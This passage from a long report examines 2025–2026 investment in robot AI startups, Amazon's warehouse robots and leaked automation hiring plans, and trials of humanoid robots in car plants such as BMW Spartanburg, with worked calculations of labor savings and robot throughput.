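An independent comparison gave a less clear result. The model page *dreamzero yam molmoact2* measured how far the movements predicted by DreamZero, GR00T N1.7 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 were from the recorded ones on 20 samples. The three were about equally accurate, but DreamZero had trained on 13 to 27 times fewer samples. The comparison didn't measure whether a robot completed any tasks.

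NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* lists weaknesses of these models. A model that learns from 2D video can misjudge depth, causing the robot's hand to stop short of an object or reach past it. Moving the model to a very different robot still takes extra training, although 10 to 20 minutes of video may be enough in some cases.

### Who has invested in the startups

Four of the six startups in the table make humanoids, and the other two, Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, develop models for other companies' robots. A valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, and most of the valuations here include the newly raised money.

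| Company | Latest completed deal | Valuation | AI developers and technology investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Over $1 billion, September 2025 | $39 billion | Nvidia, Intel, Salesforce, Qualcomm; earlier Microsoft, OpenAI and Bezos |
| 1X | $100 million, January 2024 | $820 million | OpenAI, Samsung |
| Apptronik | About $520 million, February 2026 | Over $5.5 billion | Google |
| Agility | Stock market merger, approved November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Amazon |
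| Skild AI | About $1.4 billion, January 2026 | Over $14 billion | SoftBank, Nvidia, Bezos |
| Physical Intelligence | Early 2026, reportedly about $1 billion | $11.5 billion | Alphabet, OpenAI, Bezos |

Figure describes its 2025 round as "committed capital", meaning money that investors have promised. A year later it was seeking more money at almost the same valuation. Nvidia discussed investing another $1 billion, according to IT之家's *黄仁勋焦虑AI需求降温，曝英伟达拟再投10亿美元加码人形机器人企业Figure* (2026), a summary of a report by The Information.

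1X has had more trouble raising money. Ma, Mascarenhas and Pau reported in *Humanoid Robot Developer 1X Targets $1 Billion in New Funding* that the company wanted a valuation of at least $10 billion, 12 times its previous one. According to Komo's *How much has 1X Technologies raised?*, it had not announced a deal by June 2026.

Apptronik's round added to the $415 million it had begun raising a year earlier at about a third of the valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026). Agility, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, chose to go public through a merger with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a listed company with no business of its own. Churchill's shareholders approved the merger on November 2, 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC* (2026).

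Rival AI developers have invested in Physical Intelligence. CNBC reported in November 2024 that OpenAI and Bezos had joined a $400 million round. A year later CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent Alphabet, led a $600 million round, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025). OpenAI has backed 1X, Figure and Physical Intelligence, and now competes with all three.

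### What the largest backers have bought

Microsoft invested in Figure in February 2024, in a $675 million round that also included Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and the startup funds of Intel and OpenAI (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*). Figure had no commercial product at the time. Microsoft was not among the investors Figure named in 2025.

Meta instead set up its own humanoid group in early 2025 and now has a research center for AI in the physical world across the street from Tesla's plant in Fremont, according to HumanoidMegaHub, a trade site.

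Amazon's innovation fund invested in Agility in 2022. In June 2026 Amazon and Nvidia backed the German humanoid maker NEURA, which raised up to $1.4 billion at a valuation of $7 billion (Stanciuc, *NEURA Robotics raises up to $1.4B in record robotics round*, 2026). Bezos, Amazon's founder, has separate stakes in Figure, Skild AI, Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI, which makes AI models for robots and raised $400 million in June 2026 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion*, 2026).

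SoftBank, the Japanese group that once owned Boston Dynamics, is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. In October 2025 it agreed to buy ABB's robotics division for about $5.4 billion. The division mainly makes industrial robot arms, which are already used in factories around the world. In November 2026 SoftBank led a $500 million round for Agile Robots of Munich, in which Nvidia also invested. Agile planned to make about 2,000 humanoids that year, according to Stanciuc (2026), *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*.

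### Robot money and data center money

The 2025 funding rounds for Figure, Physical Intelligence and Apptronik total about $2 billion, and the 2026 rounds for Skild AI, Physical Intelligence, NEURA, Apptronik, Agile and Generalist total about $5 billion. Technology firms provided only part of this money, and the totals leave out many smaller startups.

Far more money goes into data centers. For 2025, Alphabet reported capital spending of about $91 billion, Amazon $131 billion and Meta $72 billion. The total, about $294 billion, is nearly 150 times the $2 billion. Most of it went on servers and data centers, though Amazon's figure also includes warehouses. In early 2026 the three companies forecast combined spending of $490 billion to $520 billion for the year, about 100 times the total of the 2026 rounds.

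These figures leave out companies' internal spending on robots, such as Google DeepMind's research, OpenAI's hardware team or Tesla's factory lines. The gap would also be smaller if general-purpose models learn to control robots. Training GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini would then also train a robot controller, and some of the hundreds of billions spent on data centers would count as robot spending.

### How investors reacted in autumn 2026

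Investors had valued robot AI startups on the assumption that general-purpose models couldn't easily do the same work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra weakened that assumption in September 2026 by beating specialized models on some tests. Huxiu reports that funding for the field fell that month and that investors began asking whether general-purpose models might replace a startup. Funding also fell because stock market regulators were already examining humanoid makers' listings more strictly and sales had lagged behind valuations.

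People in the industry disagreed about how much time the startups had. Zhu Zheng, a cofounder of the Chinese AI company 极佳视界, said language model companies might absorb them within one or two years. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, and predicted that GPT-7 might completely solve robot control. Jia Peng, cofounder of another startup, thought models like Astra were three to five years from doing productive work. In a poll of more than 100 researchers at IROS, a robotics conference held that autumn, about a third said robotics research was over, but the largest group saw the new models as tools.

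Huxiu expects hardware makers and data suppliers to gain the most. SoftBank's investment in Agile, a hardware company, fits that view. Physical Intelligence's fundraising doesn't, because the company sells the type of specialized model that Astra threatened. Sacra's *Physical Intelligence* reports that in October 2026 the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year. The deal was not final by October 27. One possible reason for investors' interest is that a slow model like Astra may still need a faster one, such as π0.5, beside it. Investors seem to have become more selective without leaving the field.

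### Chip sales and the spread of automation

Nvidia's investments make sense as a way to sell chips. According to IT之家, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, worries that demand for AI will cool or that another product will replace Nvidia's chips. Three customers accounted for 44 percent of its sales in the six months to July 2026. Huang wants thousands of AI models to thrive so that Nvidia depends less on OpenAI and a few other large buyers. Robot companies are one of several sources of new customers. Nvidia also agreed to pay $6 billion, six times the amount it discussed for Figure, to license software from Poolside, an AI developer, and hire its staff.

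Figure's deal with Nscale, a data center company that Nvidia has also backed, shows how money Nvidia invests can return to it through chip sales. In September 2026 Nscale agreed to provide Figure with $3.5 billion of computing, using up to 100,000 Nvidia chips, and to become a Figure shareholder, according to Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026). Nvidia owns part of both the robot maker and its computing supplier, and sells the chips. *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the commitment as Figure's, which would be nearly twice the $1.9 billion Figure has raised in total. A high valuation in such an arrangement is weak evidence that the robots work.

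However, the tools spread regardless of Nvidia's motive. A university or a small company can now start with a free model, a simulator and a ready-made computer, which RT-2's developers did not have. Nvidia also gains from having as many robot makers as possible because it sells chips, unlike Tesla, which would gain from being the only one. Mohseni's measure of AI's independence from human workers depends on what machines can do, so a robot that Nvidia financed to sell chips would raise it as much as any equally capable robot.

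An investor's motive affects how long its funding will last. Nvidia can profit from a startup that spends years training a model and never ships a useful robot, so it has less reason than Tesla or a carmaker to insist on results. It would also have less reason to support robot makers if another market for its chips grew faster. Google, OpenAI and Tesla want the robots themselves and would probably keep investing for longer.

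Nvidia is also protected if general-purpose models outperform specialized ones. Jim Fan, who leads its robotics research, said his laboratory put Astra into the lab's own robot framework and raised scores to about 99 percent on every benchmark overnight. That is a bad sign for specialized models, perhaps including Nvidia's GR00T, but Astra also needs many AI chips, which Nvidia sells.

### The five questions for Nvidia and the startups

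Nvidia's published tests of GR00T N1 cover handling objects at a table, including packing machine parts into a bin and pouring screws from a cup. These tasks are closer to factory work than folding laundry is, but far from repairing a server rack. Figure and Nscale, which builds AI data centers, say they will explore using humanoids in Nscale's supply chain, but they haven't announced any deployments.

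GR00T reduces the human work of teaching a robot but doesn't eliminate it. For each new task, operators recorded between 15 minutes and three hours of demonstrations, and someone still had to set up the robot and the objects. Simulation can multiply those recordings thousands of times, but it doesn't reduce the work of supervising a robot on the job. The GR00T N1 tests didn't measure how often people had to intervene.

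There is no count of how many working robots run GR00T. Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures on HumanoidMegaHub, but theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Few of those robots replace workers in the AI supply chain.

The startups' own workers and suppliers build and repair the robots. Their chips come largely from Taiwanese plants, so more robots would, for now, increase the need for the people who run those plants.

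Nvidia develops AI models, but its main role here is as a supplier to the frontier AI developers and their robot partners. Google's and OpenAI's stakes in humanoid makers are small compared with their data center budgets. A developer that found a robot able to do data center work could afford to buy the company that made it outright.

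## Amazon's warehouse robots and its plans to hire fewer people

Amazon runs its robots in its own warehouses, so they pay off only if they move goods more cheaply than people do. Nvidia, by contrast, profits from selling chips to robot makers. Amazon has more than a million robots, almost none of them humanoid, while Tesla has probably built a few thousand humanoids.

### From Kiva to a million robots

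In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company that made low, wheeled robots. A Kiva robot drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker, so the worker no longer has to walk the aisles. Amazon later began designing and building its own robots, and it deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*.

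At the time Amazon had 1.56 million employees, and The Independent's *Amazon expects to have as many robots as human staff by 2027* reported that it would have as many robots as employees by the end of 2026. That may have happened. In October 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) still put the workforce at over 1.5 million. A month later, *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) estimated that the fleet might be as large as 1.5 million, about the same as the number of operations employees.

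Most of the robots in this count only move shelves or packages inside buildings designed for the purpose, as BTW Media points out, so a robot is not equivalent to a worker. An AI model called DeepFleet coordinates their movements, and Amazon expects it to make the fleet 10 percent more efficient, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers*.

### One parcel, eight steps

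Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, uses eight robot systems, and Amazon estimates that sites like it will be 25 percent more productive. Vulcan, a newer robot with a sense of touch, started in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Germany. In a warehouse that had all of these machines, a boxed toy might take this route:

1. A worker takes the toy out of a delivery tote, checks it for damage and puts it on a conveyor.
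2. Vulcan pushes the toy into a pod, a fabric bookcase with elastic bands across the front. Workers store the items that Vulcan can't handle.
3. When a customer orders the toy, a wheeled robot called Hercules carries the pod to a picking station. Hercules navigates by coded markers on the floor, in an area that only authorized specialists may enter. Another robot, Titan, carries loads twice as heavy.
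4. A worker takes the toy from the pod. Vulcan can do this instead if the toy is in the top rows or just above the floor.
5. A worker packs the toy, or a machine measures the order and makes a paper bag to fit.
6. Robin, a robot arm, lifts the parcel off a conveyor and sets it on another wheeled robot.
7. Cardinal, an arm that grips by suction, picks the parcel out of a pile, reads the label and puts it in the right cart. It can lift 50 pounds.
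8. Proteus takes the cart to the loading dock. It can haul nearly 900 pounds and follow instructions in ordinary language, and it steers around obstacles with its own sensors, so it doesn't need floor markers or a restricted area.

Amazon stores some goods in containers instead of pods, using a system called Sequoia. The company says Sequoia can identify and store inventory up to 75 percent faster. Sparrow, another arm, then moves single items from these containers into totes, which go to workers for packing.

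Most parcels are probably handled by fewer machines than this. In November 2024 Amazon was using Robin in dozens of warehouses but was still testing several newer systems or had not rolled them out widely, according to ABC News' *As Amazon expands use of warehouse robots*. Some systems never reach wide use. In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a set of robot arms that together picked, stowed and combined items. By February 2026 it had stopped using Blue Jay but kept the underlying technology for other projects, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

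### How Vulcan uses touch

Putting an item on a crowded shelf is harder for a robot than carrying the shelf. Each compartment of a pod is about a foot square and holds up to ten items on average. Aaron Parness, a robotics director at Amazon, says an ordinary industrial robot that hits something unexpected either stops or smashes through it. Amazon's Vulcan robot detects contact using sensors that measure how hard its tool pushes and grips. Amazon says the tool looks like a ruler attached to a hair straightener.

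*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics engineers, explains how a robot with such a tool works, though it doesn't use the name Vulcan. Cameras photograph the pod, and a trained model estimates how much room each compartment has behind its elastic bands. The software then matches one of up to 32 waiting items to one of up to 52 compartments. One arm hooks the bands aside while another holds the item between two paddles.

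If the compartment has no wide enough gap, the robot slides in the "ruler", a thin aluminum plank, and pushes the other goods sideways. A sensor at the base of the plank measures the force, so the robot can press firmly without crushing anything. When the goods stop moving, the position of the plank shows how wide the gap is. If the toy is too wide, for example 9 centimeters for a 7-centimeter gap, the robot backs out and returns the toy to the queue. If the toy fits, small conveyor belts inside the paddles feed it into the gap.

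The robot also uses touch to correct estimates from its cameras. A picture can't show how far a bag of clothes will squash, and estimates from pictures alone were too low by 3.6 centimeters on average. Using data from an earlier push in the same compartment brought the average error close to zero, although individual estimates were still typically about 3 centimeters too high or too low.

Hudson and colleagues analyzed 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

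| Method | Share of attempts | Success | Item returned to the queue | Item dropped, damaged or badly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using an existing gap | 80% | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Making room with the plank | 20% | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| All attempts | 100% | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

The robot stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, and people on the same floor stowed 243. It has to make about 260 attempts an hour to stow that many, and at the measured rate it drops about ten items an hour. Its sense of touch doesn't prevent all of these errors. The robot has trouble feeling whether it has let go of something very thin, and it dropped a bagged soft toy because the toy bent out of the way when it caught on the shelf.

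One worker feeds three of these robots, so an hour of that worker's time stows $3 \times 224 = 672$ items. Amazon designed the robot to handle 80 percent of items, which leaves 20 in every hundred to people. Labor for a hundred items would then be

$$\frac{80}{672}+\frac{20}{243}\approx 0.20 \text{ hours},$$

compared with 0.41 hours if people stowed all of them. That is about half the labor, before counting the people who repair the robots and pick up what they drop. The items left to people are also probably slower than average to stow.

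Taking items out of pods is less reliable. In a trial that BTW Media describes, Vulcan succeeded in 90.9 percent of its attempts to remove an item. But it completed only 4,690 of the 6,561 requests it received, or 71.5 percent, partly because its software postponed some requests without attempting them. The lower figure determines how many workers a warehouse needs, because someone has to pick the rest.

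These results support Rodney Brooks's view that robots need touch to handle objects well. They also support his preference for simple grippers, because a plank and two paddles nearly matched the speed of human hands at this job, though the same tool could not screw in a light bulb.

### The leaked hiring plans

In October 2025 the New York Times reported, based on internal strategy documents and interviews with employees, that Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*). The number would exceed 600,000 by 2033, even though Amazon aimed to sell twice as many products by then (heise online, *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots*).

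The team's goal was to automate 75 percent of operations, which would go much further than Amazon's current use of robots. Robots already play a part in about 75 percent of customer orders, but that figure includes orders where a robot only brought a shelf to a worker.

Amazon would save about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. AL24 News' *Amazon Plans Major Automation Push to Replace Over 500,000 U.S. Jobs* gives the expected total as $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. Dividing the total by the saving per item gives

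$$\frac{12.6 \text{ billion}}{0.30} = 42 \text{ billion items},$$

or 14 billion a year. Hudson and colleagues say that people stow items into pods more than 14 billion times a year, so the two leaked figures are at least plausible together. Outside analysts expected somewhat less. Morgan Stanley's estimate was $2 billion to $4 billion a year from 2027, according to Sanders (2025), in *Letter to Bezos*, in which the US senator asked what Amazon would do for the workers it displaced.

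Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy, GeekWire reports. A spokesperson also told the Times that the documents reflected one team's view, according to *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025). That may be true, but that team builds the robots, so its plans are good evidence of what Amazon's engineers think is feasible, though not of what its executives have approved.

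Months earlier, Del Rey had asked Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might need fewer as Vulcan improved. "Not less," Brady answered. He argued that more robots would bring more orders, and with them more errors that need a person and more machines that need repair.

### Avoided hiring and replacement

Brady's answer and the leaked plans can both be right. Suppose a warehouse with 1,000 workers on eight-hour shifts ships 100,000 parcels a day. The labor in each parcel is

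$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 8 \times 60}{100{,}000} = 4.8 \text{ minutes}.$$

If robots let the warehouse ship 200,000 parcels with the same 1,000 people, labor falls to 2.4 minutes a parcel. Amazon avoids hiring the 1,000 additional workers it would have needed without the robots, and dismisses nobody. If orders instead stayed at 100,000 and Amazon cut the staff to 500, labor per parcel would be the same, but half the workers would lose their jobs.

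These cases are very different for people who work in the warehouse, but both leave fewer jobs for people looking for work nearby than there would otherwise have been. High staff turnover also makes the cases harder to tell apart, because a company can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace people who leave. Del Rey reported some years ago that warehouse workers quit or lost their jobs so quickly that some Amazon teams warned of running out of people to hire.

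The leaked numbers would still allow Amazon's workforce to grow. Amazon has almost 1.2 million employees in the United States. If doubling sales required doubling that workforce, Amazon would need 2.4 million people, and avoiding 600,000 hires would leave it with 1.8 million. Labor per item would then fall by a quarter, whereas a flat headcount would cut it by half. Amazon would probably need fewer than 2.4 million people, though, because its office staff wouldn't double with its sales, so its workforce might grow much less than this estimate.

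The example also shows that using less labor per parcel is different from being able to run without workers. If every parcel still needs a person at some step, Mohseni's independence term, $\theta$, stays close to zero in the warehouse that has halved its labor per parcel, because a walkout would stop all 200,000 parcels. Each worker's absence would hold up twice as many parcels as before. But a smaller workforce is easier to replace or coerce, which is what worries Cotra.

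### Headcount and layoffs since the leak

The available figures show no collapse in employment. FreightWaves reports that Amazon's workforce grew by 3 percent in the year to early 2025, and Wilkins's figure of over 1.5 million for October 2026 suggests that it has stayed at about the same level since. That would fit a plan to grow without hiring, but the figure is too rough to show a small rise or fall. It also includes office workers and employees worldwide, while the leaked plans concerned the United States.

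In October 2026 Amazon announced its largest holiday hiring ever, according to *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (Hale, 2026). This shows that the company still relies on people when orders peak, but it is consistent with the company's plans to hire fewer people. Avoided hires are the difference between the number of people Amazon employs and the number it would have needed without robots, so they can rise even in a year of record hiring.

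Amazon's largest reported job cuts around the time of the leak came in October 2025, when it eliminated about 14,000 corporate jobs, or 4 percent of its corporate workforce. In a memo, Amazon said it was reducing bureaucracy and shifting money to its biggest bets. Chief executive Andy Jassy had written in June that AI would reduce the corporate workforce over time. Several outlets expected another round of cuts in January 2026. Del Rey thinks it is too simple to attribute the cuts mainly to AI, and warehouse robots had little to do with them.

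Warehouse staffing is a better indicator of the effect of robots. Amazon's facilities employed an average of about 670 people each in 2025, The Independent reports. Del Rey cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found this was the lowest average in 16 years. Part of the decline comes from the many small delivery depots Amazon has opened, which need fewer people with or without robots.

### New jobs, injuries and the pace of work

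Amazon says its robots have created hundreds of new categories of jobs, including floor monitors, who watch over the robots, and reliability engineers, who maintain them. Brady says that jobs fixing and managing robots pay better than the average warehouse role. Amazon pays to train workers for these jobs, and in October 2025 it promised $2.5 billion for education and skills programs, which are also open to people outside the company. But each category could contain few jobs, and the savings in the leaked documents would disappear if every robot needed its own technician.

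The evidence on injuries is mixed. Amazon's rate of recordable incidents, injuries serious enough that employers must log them, fell by 43 percent in six years, according to Koetsier. That rate covers warehouses with and without robots, and other safety measures may explain some of the fall. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) cites a study that found 77 percent more non-severe injuries at robotic warehouses, but fewer severe ones.

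Both findings make sense if robots take over heavy lifting while speeding up the rest of the job. Walking between shelves gave workers a short break from reaching and grasping, but at a picking station the next pod arrives almost at once. Del Rey writes that Amazon has at times raised its targets for workers who no longer had to walk because of robots, which could make repetitive strain injuries more likely. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, told Ars Technica that earlier automation usually took dangerous tasks away from workers, whereas Amazon's robots work beside them and can "dictate the pace of work", as Wilkins reports.

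Vulcan might help with one cause of injury. It works mainly on the top rows of a pod, about eight feet up, which people need a step ladder to reach, and on the lowest rows, where they have to crouch. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled the top rows, human stowers would work 4.5 percent faster and would no longer need the ladders.

### Profit as a motive

Cost savings are enough to explain Amazon's plans, without a theory about what AI systems want. At 14 billion items a year, saving 30 cents on each is worth $4.2 billion, which is reason enough to reduce the labor in every parcel. Executives can bring closer a world that can run without workers even if they don't intend to. Jeff Bezos had pushed staff to envision what it would take to "fully automate" operations, according to Sanders's letter, which cites the Times report.

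Amazon also has a financial reason to stop short of full automation. Once robots handle the easy 80 percent of items, each further percent costs more to automate than the last but saves no more labor. Amazon would make more money by leaving the awkward items to people, unless wages rose or the robots became much better. Lee expects the same pattern in most industries.

Progress in warehouses is also a poor guide to how quickly robots will spread elsewhere. Amazon's American workforce, including office staff, is less than 1 percent of the roughly 160 million US jobs, and warehouse picking is only part of that. Amazon also controls nearly everything its robots encounter. The floor is flat and has markers that Hercules uses to track its position, every pod has the same basic shape, and a database lists what each compartment holds. Workers can keep items that look difficult out of the robots'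 queue.

Even so, the stowing robot fails on one attempt in seven. An electrician repairing a substation can't skip the awkward parts or pass the job to someone on the next floor. Most of the physical work that AI depends on is more like that repair than like moving shelves.

### Amazon's robots and the five questions

Amazon's warehouse robots carry shelves and carts, sort parcels, and stow or pick some of the goods. Amazon also owns some of the world's largest data centers, but replacing a server has little in common with moving a shelf.

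People check incoming goods, feed the stowing robots, pick most items and handle those the machines reject or drop. Amazon doesn't publish how often people have to intervene across the whole fleet. The best partial evidence is that one person can feed three stowing robots, and that people handle more than a quarter of Vulcan's picking requests.

More than a million robots work in Amazon's warehouses every day, thousands of times the number of humanoid robots in regular commercial use. Arms that handle single items, such as Vulcan, are a small part of that fleet. In late 2025 Vulcan worked in only a couple of warehouses, though Hogg (2025) reported in Fortune that Amazon planned to add more in the United States and Germany in 2026.

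Amazon makes its own mobile robots and says it is the world's largest manufacturer of them. It therefore depends less on outside robot makers than most companies do, but its workers and technicians still have to assemble and repair the machines.

Amazon trains general-purpose models, though not the most capable ones, and is a large investor in Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. It has robots, data centers and useful work for the robots to do, which other robotics companies often lack. A better model could improve its robot arms, but most of its robots have no hands for a model to control.

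## Humanoid robots in car plants

Carmakers are testing humanoid robots to automate jobs in plants laid out for people without rebuilding the plants, whereas Amazon designs its warehouses around its robots. Fixed robots already do most of the heavy work in car plants. In the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, more than 2,000 robots and 1,000 people build 1,450 car bodies a day, and machines do 99 percent of the welding, according to BMW Group. Many of the jobs left for people involve handling parts between automated steps, such as taking them out of a container and placing them where a welding robot can reach them.

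### Figure's first robot at BMW Spartanburg

BMW and the startup Figure announced an agreement in January 2024, and BMW tried the Figure 02 humanoid for several weeks that year. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker. But BMW told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at a time, practicing outside production hours. Around March the work moved into live production, still with one robot doing one task.

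The task was to load sheet metal for welding:

1. The robot takes metal parts from a rack or bin.
2. It carries them to a welding fixture, a frame that holds the pieces in position.
3. It places three parts on the fixture, each to within 5 millimeters.
4. Fixed robot arms weld the parts and pass them on to the main line, and the cycle starts again.

Figure AI retired the robot from the plant in late 2025 and published its results in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. BMW Group repeated some of the numbers when it announced a later project, but others come only from Figure.

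| Measure | Value | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Over 1,250 hours | Figure and BMW |
| Parts loaded | Over 90,000 | Figure and BMW |
| Cars the robot helped build | Over 30,000 | Figure and BMW |
| Steps walked | About 1.2 million | Figure and BMW |
| Full cycle | 84 seconds required | Figure only |
| Loading within the cycle | 37 seconds required | Figure only |
| Loads with all three parts placed correctly | Target of over 99% per shift | Figure only |
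| Human interventions | Target of zero per shift | Figure only |

The last two rows matter most for judging how much labor the robot saved, but both are targets. Neither Figure nor BMW has published the robot's actual accuracy or number of interventions.

The published totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts a load, 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, or one for each car. Dividing the running time by the loads gives

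$$\frac{1{,}250 \times 3{,}600}{30{,}000} = 150 \text{ seconds per load},$$

well above the 84 seconds the line allowed. That doesn't prove the robot was slow. The running time may include waiting for the line, practice runs or stretches when people did the loading. But the totals can't confirm that the robot kept pace either, since a robot that loaded a fixture every 84 seconds for 1,250 hours would have completed about 54,000 loads.

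The accuracy target is 99 percent of loads, and a load counts as correct only if all three parts are in place. To meet it, a robot must place about 99.7 percent of individual parts correctly. The target would still allow four bad loads in a ten-hour shift of 84-second cycles.

The claim that the robot "contributed to the production of 30,000 cars" is accurate but easy to misread, because the robot placed three of the about 400 pieces of steel that make up each body. The Spartanburg body shop builds 30,000 bodies in about 21 days.

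Two Figure 02 robots took part in the trial at BMW's plant, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). BMW says the trial lasted ten months and Figure says eleven, but 1,250 hours of operation would fill only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays.

### What broke

Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part. It had to fit three joint movements into a small space and get rid of the heat from its motors. A small circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, through cables that flexed whenever the wrist moved. Figure removed both the board and the moving cables from its next robot, Figure 03, and connected each wrist motor controller directly to the main computer.

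Figure calls the hardware failures "minimal" but gives no count, so nobody outside the companies can work out how many hours the robot ran between repairs. The robot's weak point is close to the hand, the part that causes problems for Tesla's Optimus.

BMW reports that movements trained in the laboratory carried over to steady shift work faster than it expected. It also learned to involve its IT, workplace safety and logistics staff early. BMW had chosen the body shop because employees there were used to new machines, and automated carts already delivered nearly all the parts.

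### Figure 03's sorting job

In June 2026 BMW gave Figure 03 a harder job in Hall 52, where workers assemble the X3. The job, which BMW Group (2026) calls sequencing, is to arrange parts in the order workers need them, since different versions of the car share the same line. If a car with a sports trim comes before two standard ones, the trolley beside the line must hold the sports part first.

Parts arrive unsorted in large containers. Figure 03 picks them out, puts each one in the right slot of a trolley and pulls the trolley to a collection point, and an automated vehicle takes it from there to the line. The robot has to adjust as it works, because parts shift in transit and are arranged differently in each container. It has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, which Figure 02 lacked, and runs on Figure's own vision-language-action model, Helix 02.

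Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* reports the first demonstration of its F.03 robot doing a logistics job at the BMW plant. Reporters who watched the robot that month saw slow, stiff movements, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. "They're still slower than humans," said Ulrich Wieland, the BMW vice president in charge of logistics there, but he added that they were advancing fast.

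The robot works for four to five hours on a charge and then a second one takes over, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. A job that has to run without a break therefore needs at least two robots. A BMW spokesperson told the magazine that the company was still validating the job and gathering experience. The spokesperson would not give a target for the number of robots.

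### Tests and plans at other plants

Most other carmakers are at an earlier stage than BMW, and few publish how many robots they use.

| Plant | Robot | Task | Number at work | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Spartanburg, US | Figure 03 | Sorting parts into a trolley | Not published | Test since June 2026 |
| BMW Leipzig, Germany | Hexagon AEON (on wheels) | Battery assembly, making components | 2 | Pilot from summer 2026 |
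| Mercedes-Benz, Hungary and Germany | Apptronik Apollo 2 | Putting brackets in line order | Not published | Proof of concept, November 2026 |
| Hyundai, Georgia, US | Boston Dynamics Atlas | Sorting parts into line order | None in production | Training; production work from 2028 |
| Xiaomi car plant, China | Xiaomi's own humanoid | Loading nuts, sorting panels, folding bins | 2 in the March 2026 trial | Test; latest results July 2026 |
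| Volvo Ghent, Belgium | Hexagon AEON (on wheels) | Placing parts in fixtures | None in production | Training; pilot in first half of 2027 |
| Toyota, worldwide | Humanoids | Working alongside people | 400,000 planned | Rollout from 2028 |
| CATL battery plant, Ningde, China | Galbot S1 | Moving and picking materials | Not published | In use since March 2026 |
| FAW-Volkswagen and Dongfeng, China | UBTech Walker S | Routine plant and assembly tasks | Not published | Announced mid-2024 |

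BMW tested AEON at Leipzig in December 2025 and again from April 2026, before the pilot. BMWBlog reported that the goal was to have both robots in full production by the end of 2026, and that 20 demonstrations are enough to teach AEON a task. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reported that both machines were still being tested and quoted critics who consider the technology expensive and unproven at scale.

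Volvo's project uses the same robot, AEON. Its first job is to place components into two fixtures, which it learns by copying a demonstration. Volvo wants it in production from mid-2027 (Leggett, 2026, *Volvo Cars trains Hexagon Robotics’ humanoids for manufacturing*). Toyota plans the largest rollout, with 400,000 robots that would work alongside people (Youd, 2026, *Toyota to deploy humanoid robots at its global plants from 2028*).

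China has the most announcements, but some of the least clear evidence. UBTech, a Shenzhen robot maker, announced projects with FAW-Volkswagen and Dongfeng in 2024, and its logistics venture has placed nearly 10,000 robots in car plants, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). Gasgoo doesn't say that those robots are humanoid, and plants have long used wheeled carts for logistics. The evidence for Galbot, also called Galaxy General, is stronger. Its robot passed CATL's acceptance test in March 2026 and has replaced people in some handling and picking jobs, although CATL makes batteries, not cars.

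The largest order with a published number went to AgiBot, a Shanghai company. In August 2025 the car-parts maker Fulin P.M. bought nearly 100 of AgiBot's two-armed wheeled robots, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025).

IntelliNews' *China deploys an army of humanoid robots to car factories* describes a mass deployment that replaces workers, but Gasgoo's *The "Schism" in Humanoid Robotics* reports that humanoids rarely fill a shift even on factory floors. Gasgoo specializes in the Chinese car industry, and carmakers' behavior fits its account better. In 2025 XPeng, which makes both cars and humanoids, put its robot's efficiency at about 20 percent of a person's, according to China Daily. XPeng plans to send the first mass-produced units to its own shops and campuses.

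### Xiaomi's nut station

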